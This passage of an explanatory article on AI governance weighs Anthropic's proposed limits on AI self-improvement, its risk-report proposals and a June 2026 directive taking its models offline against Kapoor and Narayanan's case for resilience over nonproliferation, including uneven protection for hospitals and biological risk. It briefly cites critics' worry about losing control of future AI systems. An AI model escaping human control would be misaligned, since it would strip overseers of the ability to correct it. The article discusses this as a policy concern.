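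Both critics worry mainly about losing control of future systems, and the pace of the frontier matters most for that risk. For old models, Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model may matter more than the waiting period. Lifland's group estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But it let the company move staff to security work, where they fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). If those repairs prevent the theft of a model's weights, they will also keep the high-water mark from jumping to that model's level.

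Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, but not when someone finds a new technique for an old model. Anthropic has also proposed that companies publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. These reports could cover such techniques if they included every model a company still offers, though for published weights they could only warn people.

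### Emergency powers and uneven protection

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is best understood as a "normal technology", distrust attempts to hold capabilities back by force. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who would not cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

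The directive of June 2026, which took Anthropic's newest models offline, had all three. Amodei's proposed power to block models would also be precautionary, but Congress would have to authorize it, and officials would have to follow a defined procedure.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some milder measures. They think tests before release could give defenders useful time, and they call chip export controls a modest step. But if nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by only a few months, they would put most of the effort into resilience. They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could make it ineffective. A country that had relied on it would then have few other defences.

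They point out that governments have been wrong before about which knowledge is dangerous. The United States restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automatic tools for finding software flaws have also outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive because software makers used them on their own code.

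This history supports their case best for well-maintained software. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies are poorly defended, and that the change to AI-driven attacks will not be smooth. They also explain that governments keep neglecting resilience because it needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local authorities, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Restricting the companies that create a risk is also more satisfying than paying for everybody else's defences.

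That raises a question of fairness, because restrictions on releases put much of the cost on AI companies and their customers, while adaptation puts it on everyone who has to install a defence. In the earlier example, the average hospital was exposed for 4.7 months, but the last one was exposed for 15 months. The organisations that wait longest will usually be those with the least money and the fewest technical staff. A government could shorten their wait by paying for their defences first, which would probably protect more people than giving better tools to a bank that already has a security department.

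Some critics consider the focus on buffers unjust because planning for hypothetical terrorists takes attention from everyday harms, such as leaks of personal data. Some capabilities have no buffer left. For example, open-weight image models can already make fake sexual images of real people, so governments can only punish the people who make these images, get them removed and help the victims.

For biology, the main worry is that any realistic buffer is too short. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei feared that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against those viruses would take several years at best. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always work, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

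A more pessimistic possibility is that attack is so much easier than defence that no amount of warning would be enough. People who test physical security can often walk into buildings, and even water plants, that seem well protected. But such weaknesses have existed for a long time and hardly anyone has used them to kill large numbers of people, perhaps because few people want to. That is some comfort about attacks that are already easy, but less about engineered diseases, because few people have ever had the skill to make one and we don't know how many others would have tried if they could.
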